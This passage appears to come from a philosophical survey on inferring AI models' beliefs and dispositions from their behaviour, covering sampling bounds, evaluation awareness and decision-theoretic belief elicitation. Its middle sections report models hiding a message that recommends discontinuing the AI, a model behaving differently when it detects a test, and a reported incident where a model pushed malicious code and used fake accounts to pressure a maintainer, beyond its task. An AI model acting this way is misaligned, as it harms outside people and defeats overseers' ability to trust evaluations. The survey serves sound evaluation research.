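More importantly, the bound holds only for contexts drawn in the same way as the tests. If no context is more than ten times as common in real use as in the tests, the exception rate in use can be at most ten times the rate in the tests. After 1,000 tests with no exceptions, the bound is then 3%. The calculation doesn't cover contexts that occur in use but never in the tests. For example, conversations in English with the owner don't show what the assistant will do when a guest writes to it in Welsh.

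### Mostly and always

Sampling can therefore support the claim that a model mostly acts as if P, where P is some proposition, but not that it always does. However many clean tests we run, 3/n stays above zero, and a model that behaves differently in a few contexts could have produced the same results. To get from "mostly" to "always", we have to assume something about how untested contexts resemble tested ones, and quus is a policy for which the natural assumption fails.

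It may be enough to show that the assistant mostly behaves like a believer, since on Schwitzgebel's account a believer only has to match the stereotype closely enough. But he gives more weight to some dispositions than to others, whereas a random sample gives every conversation the same weight. Suppose the assistant always says there is beer, but whenever it places a grocery order, it orders more as if there were none. If only one conversation in 1,000 involves a grocery order, a random sample of 1,000 conversations has a 37% chance of including none. The assistant would then pass, even though ordering is one of the best ways to tell whether it believes what it says.

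Testers would do better to run 300 orders, 300 questions from the owner and 300 requests for ideas for a guest. If the model passes every test, the upper bound is 1% for each kind of task. But testers first have to decide which differences between contexts matter.

### Measuring a disposition as we measure fragility

*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that all AI evaluation should begin with that decision. We measure how fragile a glass is by finding out how much force it takes to break it. Developers, by contrast, usually give a model a fixed set of problems and report the percentage it gets right.

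Voudouris and colleagues compare scoring a model on a benchmark to taking the temperature of tea without a theory of heat. Someone dips several tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands into a cup. Five of the eight indicators respond, so the tea scores 62.5%. Hotter tea would tend to score higher, but the score depends on which indicators happened to be available, and nobody could use it to predict what much hotter tea would do. They think a score of 62.5% on a mathematics benchmark has the same faults.

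They propose to estimate a function instead:

p(v | x, θ)

Here v is the behaviour of interest, x stands for measured features of the context, and θ stands for the properties of the system that affect v. The work has four steps:

1. Say which system the measurement is about, for example a model alone or a model behind an output filter.
2. Say which features of the context should affect the behaviour.
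3. Measure those features without using the system's own results. Otherwise a "difficult" problem is just one that models get wrong.
4. Keep the system fixed, vary the features and record how the probability of v changes.

For arithmetic, x might include the number of steps, the length of the numbers and how much carrying they require. If a model adds correctly up to fifteen digits and then drops a carry, its curve would fall sharply after fifteen, but an average over a mixed set of sums would hide this.

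Voudouris and colleagues apply their method to capabilities, which vary with how demanding a task is, and propensities, which vary with incentives. The method also suits beliefs. Suppose two household assistants each act on the presence of beer in 90% of tests. One fails to do so in a tenth of its conversations, whatever their length. The other fails only when the camera image is at least 50,000 tokens back in the conversation, and then it always fails. In a very long conversation, we would expect the first to act on the beer's presence 90% of the time and the second to fail. We might also say that the first is unreliable in acting on its belief, while the second loses the belief.

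A curve can also support predictions about untested conditions. Engineers estimate how much load a material can bear without breaking it, and Voudouris and colleagues similarly hope to learn about dangerous behaviour from safe tests. Such a prediction assumes that the curve continues as expected. Engineers have well-tested theories to support that assumption, but Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that there is no mature theory of which features matter for AI systems. The curve will not show the effect of a feature that nobody thinks to vary.

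Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, used a method of this kind on a large scale. They studied when models take actions that people would disapprove of. In one scenario, an assistant that picks out important messages for a chief executive can hide one that recommends discontinuing the AI. The researchers varied twelve features across eleven scenarios, such as whether the AI's goals conflicted with those of the people it worked for, and collected 628,653 responses from 23 models. They then fitted a logistic regression:

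P(unsanctioned action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁(F₁) − … − c₁₂(F₁₂)))

In this equation, b sets the baseline for a given model and scenario, and each c gives the effect of one feature F on the odds of the action. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 33% to 50% count as effects of about the same size, because each roughly doubles the odds.

Giving the model a goal and creating a conflict of goals were among the features with the largest effects. When either had a clear effect on a model in a scenario, it made unsanctioned action more likely 92% of the time. Whether the action would achieve anything made little difference. This might mean the models cared little about consequences. But Järviniemi and colleagues say they don't know whether the models had the intended beliefs about what their actions would achieve, so, as in Chisholm's objection, the actions alone don't show what the models wanted.

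The scenarios were unusual. Early versions typically produced no unsanctioned actions, so the researchers revised them until some appeared. They tried their revisions on random combinations of features to avoid favouring any one, but the results may still not carry over to ordinary use. The Claude 4.5 models also often wrote that they might be in a test, and changing the features changed how often they did so. A conflict of goals, for instance, is more common in tests than in ordinary work, so adding one may also have made a scenario look more like a test.

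### When tests are recognisable

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a theorem about models that can respond to signs of a test. It concerns alignment, meaning whether a model reliably follows the intended norms. The theorem uses these terms:

- A history h = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ, aₜ) is a record of a tester's inputs o and the model's responses a.
- An evaluation regime E is a finite testing procedure, and H_E is the set of histories that it can produce.
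- A hypothesis θ says how the model would behave in every possible history.
- A signal z is any information available to the model that is correlated with the testing procedure, such as a typical format. Each hypothesis gives a policy π_θ(a | h, z), which may depend on the signal.

Two hypotheses are indistinguishable under a set of tests E if they assign the same probability to every set of results the tests could produce. The indistinguishability set of the true hypothesis contains every hypothesis that is indistinguishable from it, including itself. The tests can identify the true hypothesis only if nothing else is in that set.

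The theorem assumes that testers observe the model only in the finite set H_E, that the possible hypotheses include some under which the model's behaviour depends on the signal, and that there are two hypotheses, θ and θ′, whose policies agree throughout H_E but differ elsewhere. It follows that no test within E can distinguish θ from θ′.

To prove this, take any history in H_E. For a given signal, its probability is the product of the probabilities of the tester's inputs and the probabilities of the model's responses. The inputs have the same probabilities under both hypotheses because the tester's procedure sets them, and the responses have the same probabilities by assumption. The products are therefore equal, and they stay equal when we average over the signals that occur in tests:

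P_θ(h) = P_θ′(h) for every h in H_E

Any score that testers compute from these histories is also equally likely under both hypotheses, so no method of choosing between the hypotheses from the scores can do better than guessing.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the result with simulated agents that must cross a bridge over lava. In the tests, the bridge always has blue guardrails. One agent always takes the safe path. The other takes that path when it detects plenty of guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. In 100,000 test runs, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In a simulation of real use, where the guardrails were present only half the time, the first agent failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

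Most of the theorem is ordinary underdetermination, the point that a finite set of observations fits more than one theory. Under the third assumption, two hypotheses already agree on every test and differ elsewhere, and the proof would work without any signal. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that philosophers of science have long made similar observations, but says the distinctive part is that a test can influence the behaviour it measures.

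The signal matters because it affects how large the undetected difference can be. If we draw 1,000 tests at random from ordinary use and find no exceptions, many hypotheses still fit, but we can be fairly confident that exceptions make up less than 0.3% of ordinary use. If every test contains a signal that ordinary use lacks, that bound no longer applies to ordinary use, where the exception rate could be as high as 100%. Running a million more tests with the same signal would not lower that limit. This is how the second agent could seem almost perfect in the tests and fail nearly half the time afterwards.

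Santos-Grueiro also derives a more encouraging result:

V ≤ √(2 × I)

The signal a model receives may carry information about whether it is in a test. This information can be measured on a scale where 0 means none and 0.69 is enough to settle the question. If the signal carries 0.005, the probability of any response or group of responses can differ between tests and real use by at most ten percentage points. Testers can therefore limit how misleading their results are by making tests hard to recognise, although many hypotheses will still fit the results.

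To show that a language model can have a policy of this kind, Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model to give one response when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced real use. On new prompts, it gave the intended response every time. When the announcements were reworded, it did so in only 15.9% of cases, and in most of the others it gave neither of the two permitted responses. Santos-Grueiro argues that because such a policy was easy to produce, ordinary training can't be relied on to rule it out. But deliberately training a model to switch shows only that such models are possible, and is weak evidence about how often they arise unintentionally.

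The theorem also applies to belief, because its proof doesn't depend on what the hypotheses are about. One hypothesis might be that the household assistant acts on the presence of beer in every conversation, and the other that it does so only in conversations that look like tests. A dispositionalist will say that the assistants described by these two hypotheses differ in what they believe, or at least in how fully they believe it. The difficulty is greater for a representationalist, because even an infinite set of tests might not distinguish a believer from a machine like Block's lookup table.

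We have less reason to expect such switching for most beliefs than for alignment. A model with harmful goals might benefit from hiding them during tests, but it is hard to see what an assistant would gain by seeming to believe that there is beer. A model's behavior could still depend on the test format by accident, for example if it learns facts from exam questions and fails to use them elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro's theorem covers both accidental and strategic dependence. Avoiding its conclusion requires rejecting one of its assumptions, for instance by assuming enough about how a system makes choices that its model of the world can be inferred from them.

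### Can models recognise tests?

Researchers call a model evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on signs that it is in a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test from acting on that recognition. A model may do either without mentioning it.

There is good evidence that models can recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes an earlier study in which nine leading models judged whether each of 1,000 transcripts came from a test. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of models working as agents. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used probes on the activations of six open models and could tell with moderate accuracy whether each model was in a test. In the one model family whose training stages the study could compare, this information was already present in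 the base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Tests often look different from other text, and a model can pick up the difference by learning to predict text, without any plan to deceive the testers.

Models' statements about being tested are a poor measure of whether they recognise a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats such statements as a lower bound on recognition, because models may leave their suspicions out of their written reasoning and developers often show outsiders only part of that reasoning. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), asking a model afterwards does not show whether it recognised the test while responding, because it may have thought of the possibility only when asked.

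The evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less likely to mention a test. In some cases the model then became more likely to misbehave when given an opportunity. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who added remarks about being in a test to the written reasoning of open models, or removed them, and found at most small effects on the answers. Both findings could be right, because deleting a remark from a model's reasoning leaves in place whatever led the model to write it, and that may be what affects the answer.

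### Better behaviour or better detection?

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with a live internet connection. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It also stated that the people it was targeting were simulated.

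In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with several models. Each model continued from a summary of the earlier work, and a simulator made up the results of its actions, so nothing reached the internet. Most models often continued the attack, but Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 never did. After reading its reasoning, the researchers thought this might be partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested.

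They examined the question further in a separate evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise, and the main reason in its written reasoning for not going through with an attack.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
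| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but their reasoning suggests different dispositions. If an attack were easier, we might expect GPT-5.5 to attempt it and Opus 5.5 to still refuse. Testers could check this by varying the attack's difficulty, as Voudouris and colleagues recommend.

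Anthropic's later models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and it identified one 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for. Both rates were much higher for the later models. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently credit the lower attack rates to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

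The two explanations are hard to separate because they predict the same results in any test that the model recognises. A model that training has made unwilling to attack strangers will not attack them in such a test, and neither will a model that is unwilling only when it suspects a test. The explanations make different predictions for cases where the model suspects nothing, but researchers can observe fewer of these cases as models get better at recognising tests. Both explanations could be partly true, since a more capable model may be better at noticing both the limits of its task and signs of a test.

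One could count only the runs in which the model doesn't mention a test. Suppose a new model never attacks in 100 runs and mentions a test in 70 of them. The other 30 runs put an upper bound of about 10% on its attack rate when it doesn't mention a test, compared with 3% from all 100 runs. Even 10% may be too low, because the model may have recognised some of those 30 tests without saying so. The scenarios that don't make it suspicious may also be the ones that give it the least reason to attack.

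More realistic tests would help. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built a simulated AI laboratory, and the models they tested could not reliably distinguish its transcripts from those of real use. The models could still tell tests from real use in other cases when asked, so testers have to check each new set-up and recheck it for each new model.

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. A model may hold back from an attack if it thinks researchers are judging its conduct, but may see no harm in going ahead if it thinks the targets are imaginary. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra said that the results of its actions were fabricated, yet it tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. It was right that nobody could get hurt, but the attacks were still outside its task. We can't tell from those runs alone whether it would have attacked people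 it believed to be real.

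## When do choices reveal beliefs?

Even an investigator who could watch a system make every choice it might face would still have Chisholm's problem, because what a system chooses depends on what it wants as well as on what it believes. Decision theorists try to separate the two by offering bets. Baccelli points out in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (2015) that a person who bets on rain is trying to profit from what she expects the weather to do, not to change it. If we know that she prefers more money to less, her choice of bets suggests which events she thinks are more likely.

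### From bets to credences

In a 1926 essay, Frank Ramsey described how to infer numerical credences from such choices. Suppose Amina sells ice cream from a market stall, and we want to know her credence that it will rain tomorrow.

1. We look for something that she doesn't care about in itself and considers as likely as not, such as a coin landing heads. If she doesn't mind whether she wins a prize on heads or on tails, her credence in heads is 0.5.
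2. We use the coin to measure how much she values prizes. If she is indifferent between £80 for certain and a coin toss for £60 or £100, then £80 is worth exactly halfway between the other two sums to her.
3. We offer her a ticket that pays £100 if it rains and nothing otherwise. If she is indifferent between this ticket and £80 for certain, her credence in rain is the value of £80 divided by the value of £100.

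For sums this small, each extra pound may well be worth the same to her. Her credence then comes out as 80/100, or 0.8.

In 1954 Leonard Savage proved a much more general result, now the standard example of a representation theorem. He defined an act as anything that gives a prize in each possible state of the world, as the ticket gives £100 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. His theorem applies to anyone whose preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms. In words, the main ones are:

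- She can rank any two acts, and if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- If two acts give the same prize in some state, that prize makes no difference to which act she prefers.
- Which of two prizes she prefers doesn't depend on the state in which she would receive it.
- Which of two events she would rather bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prize.
- She is not indifferent between all acts.
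- If she prefers one act to another, she can divide the states into events so unlikely that changing the prize in any one of them wouldn't reverse her preference.

(A further axiom deals with acts that have infinitely many possible prizes.) If Amina satisfies the axioms, she acts as if she were maximising expected utility. With finitely many states, we can write this as

EU(f) = Σ p(s) × u(f(s))

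Here f(s) is the prize that act f gives in state s, u is the value of that prize to her, and p(s) is her credence in s. Savage also proved that only one set of credences fits her preferences in this way. It seems someone who knew all her preferences could work out her credence in anything without asking her.

### The same choices from different credences

In Savage's formula, u depends on the prize and not on the state, so £100 is worth as much to Amina in the rain as in the dry. Suppose that we drop this assumption and write uₛ for the value of a prize in state s. We can then choose any other credences p′, as long as they give every state some probability, and adjust the values to match:

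u′ₛ = (p(s) / p′(s)) × uₛ

The expected utility of every act stays the same, because p′(s) cancels:

Σ p′(s) × u′ₛ(f(s)) = Σ p′(s) × (p(s) / p′(s)) × uₛ(f(s)) = Σ p(s) × uₛ(f(s))

Amina's credences seemed to be 0.8 for rain and 0.2 for a dry day. If we replace both with 0.5, we have to multiply the value of money by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 when it rains and by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 when it stays dry.

| Credence in rain | Value of £1 if it rains | Value of £1 if it stays dry | Expected value of £80 for certain | Expected value of £100 only if it rains |
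|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 80 | 80 |

The two descriptions also predict the same choice for every other bet. The one with a credence of 0.5 is plausible. If it rains, Amina will sell no ice cream but will still have to pay for her pitch, so a pound could easily be worth four times as much to her. She may like the ticket because it pays out when she is short of money.

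Counting £100 on a day without customers and £100 on a good day as different prizes conflicts with Savage's method, which requires her to rank acts that give every prize in every state. One such act would give her the prize "£100 on a day without customers" on a sunny day with plenty of customers, and nobody can offer her that.

Some differences in value do show up in people's choices. Baccelli discusses Mr Smith, whose wife is about to have an operation that will either cure or kill her. Suppose he gives each outcome a credence of 0.5. If she lives, £x will be worth x to him, but if she dies, he will become more cautious and it will be worth only √x. He can bet either that she will die, or that she will live and the one red ball will be drawn from a bag of five, which has a probability of 0.1. For a prize of £100, the first bet is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the second 0.1 × 100 = 10. For a prize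 of £9, they are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. Unlike Amina's preferences, which break none of Savage's axioms, his break one, because which event he prefers to bet on depends on the prize. An investigator can therefore tell that something is wrong.

The resulting errors can be large. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) describes a woman who thinks her paralysed husband has a 10% chance of recovering. She is willing to pay at most $10,000 for an insurance policy that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. An investigator who assumed that money was worth the same to her either way would conclude that she thought he had a 90% chance of recovering. But she values money much more if he recovers, because they can then spend it together. For these numbers to work, a dollar must be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers. That ratio is extreme, but a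 ratio of four was enough to make Amina's probability of 0.5 look like 0.8.

Economists often ask people for a probability and pay them more the closer it is to what happens. Choosing which probability to report is then itself a choice among bets, so this method doesn't help. The wife would maximise her expected utility by reporting 90%.

### Ways to tell the descriptions apart

The economist Robert Aumann put this problem to Savage in a letter. Savage admitted that it was serious but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along", as Tsakas (2025) recounts in *Belief identification by proxy*. Some theorists have argued that there is no problem because both descriptions predict the same choices among bets. That is a good answer for someone who only wants to predict bets, but it doesn't help an employer who wants to rely on the wife's opinion and will extend her husband's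 contract only if his chance of recovery is above 80%. People who use an AI model's forecasts are usually in the employer's position.

Investigators could ask the wife what she would choose if she knew that her husband's chance of recovery was one half. She would then be indifferent between $1 if he recovers and $81 if he does not, which reveals how her valuation of money depends on his health. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) argues that any complete solution has to use preferences that go beyond actual choices, as this one does. Other methods observe people who can influence the outcome themselves, but Baccelli argues that the problem is solvable even when they cannot. Hypothetical questions are easy to put to a language model, and its answers are part of its policy. But an investigator who relies on those answers has to assume that the model means them. Bets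 were attractive partly because they seemed to make this assumption unnecessary.

Tsakas's own solution uses bets on something other than the husband's health. Suppose the husband enters a drug trial without knowing it. His wife knows that he has an equal chance of getting the drug or a placebo. The investigator offers her bets on which he received, some of which count only if he recovers and others only if he doesn't. Within each group of bets his health is fixed, so her feelings about it shouldn't affect her choices.

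Suppose these bets show that her credence in the placebo is 0.2 if he recovers and 0.6 if he stays paralysed. Let r be her credence that he will recover, given that he is in the trial. Since her overall credence in the placebo is 0.5,

0.2r + 0.6(1 − r) = 0.5, so r = 0.25

By Bayes' theorem, her credence that he will recover if he gets the placebo is 0.2 × 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.1. A placebo makes no difference to his chances, so this is also her credence that he will recover without the trial, and the investigator has found the right answer. The method still assumes that she doesn't care which treatment he had if his health turns out the same either way, and her choices can't confirm this. But it is much easier to believe than that she doesn't care about his health.

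### If the agent may be irrational

Amina and the wife both maximise expected utility. Real people don't always do this, and AI models presumably don't either. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how little we can infer if we assume nothing about rationality.

They suppose that an investigator knows an agent's whole policy π and how its environment works, and wants to know its goals. They represent goals by a reward function R, which gives a score to each action in each situation. They call whatever turns the reward function into behaviour a planner, which includes all the agent's biases and false beliefs. An explanation is then a planner and a reward function such that

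planner(R) = π

They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner satisfies this equation. The proof takes one line, because a planner could produce π whatever the reward function was. Applied to Geronimo, who goes to the terminal to meet his aunt, their construction gives several strange explanations that fit everything he would ever do:

- He wants nothing and acts entirely from fixed habits.
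- At each moment he wants only to do exactly what he then does.
- He wants never to see his aunt, and he always chooses the means that serve his aims worst.

We can't use simplicity alone to reject these explanations, or to tell whether Geronimo wants to meet his aunt or avoid her. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward function. Given a program for the ordinary explanation, we can calculate Geronimo's policy and convert it into either of the first two strange explanations with a little extra code. Adding two minus signs to the ordinary program gives the explanation in which he hates his aunt. The programs for the strange explanations therefore can't be much longer than the program for the ordinary one.

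Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the ordinary explanation is probably longer than the simplest strange ones, because it has to specify human biases in detail. They support this informally and label it a conjecture. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language. Someone could invent a language in which a single character stood for the right explanation, but they would need to know that explanation first.

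Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conclude that a preference for simple interpretations is not enough to infer beliefs from a policy, and that we also need what they call normative assumptions, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They infer that people must already share some assumptions of this kind, since people often agree about what others want.

### Charity

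Davidson and Lewis each proposed such assumptions and called them charity. Davidson held that an interpreter has to treat a speaker as mostly consistent and mostly right about obvious things. Lewis held that the beliefs and desires we attribute to people should be the ones they ought to have, given their life history, and should also make sense of what they do.

Charity rules out the interpretation on which Geronimo chooses the worst means to his ends. It can also settle Amina's case, if we know enough about her. If the forecast she read gave a 50% chance of rain and she can barely afford her pitch, charity favours a credence of 0.5. If the forecast gave 80% and she is rich, it favours 0.8. Her bets don't reveal her evidence or circumstances, so the investigator has to look at those separately.

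Wilder argues that interpreting language models requires a similar assumption. We could rationalise anything a model did by attributing strange enough beliefs and preferences to it, so we have to compare the beliefs we attribute to it with what a rational agent ought to believe in its position, even though nobody fully meets that standard.

A charitable interpreter will be slow to notice beliefs that really are bizarre. Davidson would accept this, since he thought that having beliefs partly consists in being mostly interpretable in this way. But if charity is only a rule of inference, it can give the wrong answer. When interpreting people, we can at least rely on shared needs and senses. We can often say what a model ought to believe given its training documents and the text in its context, but people agree much less about what a system with that history ought to want.

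### When the goal is known

Developers often know what an agent is trying to do, because they gave it the task. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the agent is competent, knowing what it is trying to do is enough to recover a world model from its policy. A world model here is the probability of each possible next state of the environment, given its current state and the agent's action.

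The assumptions are that the environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent always sees which state it is in, can get from any state to any other, and doesn't act at random. An agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to a certain length, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. A smaller δ means a more competent agent.

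Suppose that the agent controls a robot next to a lamp with a faulty switch. Each press lights the lamp with probability P, after which the lamp goes out again. We give the robot an either-or goal, which it can achieve in two ways:

- raise its left arm, then press the switch 25 times and light the lamp at most k times
- raise its right arm, then press the switch 25 times and light the lamp more than k times

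Raising an arm commits the robot to a choice, so its first movement is a bet. We start with k = 0 and increase k until the robot switches from its right arm to its left. If P is 0.5, the probability of lighting the lamp more than 11 times is 0.655, so the right arm is better at k = 11. The left arm is better by the same margin at k = 13, and the two are equally good at k = 12. The robot therefore switches at k = 12 or 13. Dividing that k by 25 gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52 for P.

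Richens and colleagues prove a general limit on the error of such an estimate P̂:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the number of steps in the goal. The lamp goal has 51, one for raising an arm and two for each press and its result. If P = 0.5 and δ = 0, the error is at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1. δ = 0 means that the robot succeeds as often as the best possible agent, which still fails half the time at k = 12. If the robot's chance of success were only a quarter of the best possible, the limit would be 0.2, and goals of 201 steps would bring it back to 0.1.

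The method is less informative about rare events, because a competent agent can get by without knowing how often they happen. If P is 0.01, the error limit for 51 steps is about 0.02, twice the true probability.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. With goals of up to 50 steps, the average error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which the theorem assumes does not happen. But these agents were built to learn an explicit world model and plan with it, so the experiment tests the extraction method, and the case for world models in other kinds of agent depends on the theorem.

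### Agents that look one step ahead

A second theorem by Richens and colleagues concerns agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Suppose such an agent wants a lamp to be lit at the next moment and has two switches. If it always chooses the red switch over the blue one, we can infer that red is at least as likely to work. But both might work 90% of the time, or both 1% of the time. According to the theorem, the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind put no limit on any single probability. The proof uses environments in which the agent's action makes no difference, so any policy is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

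Amina's bets were also about a single day, but they revealed her numerical probability of rain because she compared a ticket that pays if it rains with a guaranteed sum, whose value to her we had measured with a coin. The one-step agent only compares different ways of reaching the same outcome, so its choices show which way it thinks is more likely to work, but not how likely.

### Random choices and hidden states

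The 2025 theorem doesn't cover agents that act partly at random, as language models usually do. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends it to these agents and requires competence only on average over the either-or goals. If one way of achieving a goal would succeed with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, an agent that chooses the worse way with probability w falls short of the best possible agent by a fraction 0.75w. An agent that falls only 3% short must choose the better way 96% of the time. When the two ways are nearly equally likely to succeed, choosing the worse one barely lowers the agent's success rate, so its choices are weaker evidence of what it expects.

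Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves a separate bound for random policies. For the lamp, with 25 presses and δ = 0, this bound raises the limit on the error from 0.1 to about 0.18. The proof requires δ below one half. An agent that tossed a coin to decide which arm to raise would do at least half as well as the best possible agent, and its choices would reveal nothing about the switch.

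Cifuentes also shows that the result applies when the agent can't see which state it is in, even if it sees the same thing in every state. The result holds because the goals concern what really happens, whether or not the agent can tell. An agent that wandered at random would eventually make all 25 presses, so only the choice of which arm to raise first requires knowledge. If the goals instead concerned what the agent observes, an agent that always saw the same thing could be perfect without knowing anything about the switch.

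Nayebi's results for hidden states use tests about observations. A competent agent's memory must distinguish between histories that lead to clearly different test results, but it needn't track differences that don't affect any test. Competence also doesn't reveal how the hidden states really change. What we can recover this way therefore depends on which goals the agent can achieve.

### What about false beliefs?

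Competence here means success in the real environment, so an agent with badly wrong expectations wouldn't be competent. Suppose the robot acts as if the switch works 90% of the time, but it actually works 50% of the time. At k = 18 the robot raises its right arm, expecting to light the lamp 22 or 23 times, although its real chance of lighting it more than 18 times is below 1%. The theorem guarantees nothing about such an agent. We can use it to recover only beliefs that are nearly true, and we could have predicted those by studying the switch.

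If we used the method on this robot anyway, the robot would switch arms at k = 23, giving an estimate of 0.92, which is close to what it seems to believe. Richens and colleagues describe a version of the theorem that covers such cases. It assumes that the agent has a world model and does nearly as well as possible according to that model, rather than that the agent does well in the real world. The same method then recovers the model, whether it is true or false.

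This assumption is weaker than Savage's, because the agent can plan imperfectly and doesn't have to rank every act. But it is harder to check, because although an investigator can measure how often a robot succeeds, she can't tell whether its behaviour fits its world model until she knows what the model is. So she again relies on a kind of charity, this time assuming that the robot is coherent rather than that its beliefs are true.

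She also has to be right about the goal. Suppose the robot believes correctly that the switch works half the time, but values success with its right arm four times as much as success with its left. It will switch arms at k = 15, as it would if it had no preference and believed that P was 0.6. Longer goals reduce the error from a fixed preference like this one. With 2,500 presses, the preference could change the estimate by at most 0.02. But a preference that varied freely with k could produce the same choices as any belief, just as Amina's need for money led her to choose as she would have with a higher credence in rain.

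The theorems also cover only beliefs about how likely an action is to have a certain result when the agent can try it repeatedly. They don't cover a belief that the Pilgrims landed in 1620, or our household assistant's belief that there is beer in the fridge now, although they might cover its expectations about what happens when it orders more. Some of the assistant's actions also don't fit the theorems' assumptions, since it can't unsend a message and return to where it started.

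### Does the agent believe the model we extract?

Scientists can estimate past rainfall from the width of a tree's rings, but this doesn't show that the tree has beliefs about rainfall. Richens and colleagues likewise claim that a competent agent's policy contains all the information in a world model, not that the agent uses that information to plan or knows it in any deeper sense.

The robot differs importantly from the tree because the information about the switch affects what the robot does. For every value of k, the robot chooses the arm that would best serve its goal if the switch worked half the time, so it at least partly fits Stalnaker's definition of belief. But so does a machine like Block's that looks up the right arm in a table, and anyone who denied that Block's machine had beliefs will deny that this one does.

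For a representationalist, the information must exist somewhere in the network, since the policy depends on the network's activity. But it could be spread over many separate rules, one for each value of k, with nothing that represents P itself, in which case the agent would never use the number we calculated.

A dispositionalist can check whether the robot's other behavior fits the estimate inferred from its choice of arms. If that choice implies a probability of 0.5 that the switch works, we could ask the robot how often the switch works, or see whether it brings a torch when it has time for only one press. If it brings the torch and says that the switch works about half the time, we have good reason to say that it believes this. If it says 90% and leaves the torch behind, the estimate describes little beyond how it chooses arms.

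## Do current language models act on one belief across different questions?

We could check our estimate of what the robot believes by seeing whether it brings a torch. Smolin and Wilder ran a similar check on nine language models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They asked each model different questions about the same case and tested whether some of its answers predicted the others.

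The cases came from three domains. In the medical cases, the model read a short patient profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the Werewolf cases, it read part of a game and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the scientific cases, it read the materials for a survey experiment and judged whether the average response would be higher under condition A or B.

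Three of the 16 questions about each case asked how likely something was, for instance as a number or on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve asked for a decision under a stated rule, and each rule came in three versions:

- Screen the patient if the probability of kidney disease is at least 10%.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a sick patient is nine times as bad as screening a healthy one.
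- Accept or decline a bet that wins nine points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not.

At a credence of z, the bet is worth 9z − (1 − z) points on average, which is positive when z is above 10%. The second version has the same cut-off. Anyone who only wants the best average result should therefore give the same answer to all three. The cut-offs under the other rules are 5%, 20% and 33.3%.

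### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder suppose that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all of a model's answers about a case. They interpret it as the model's credence. Once z is fixed, they treat the answers as independent of one another, so any connection between the answers has to come from z. The probabilities that the model states are scattered around z. For a yes-or-no decision,

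odds of a yes = (odds of z / odds of t)ᵇ

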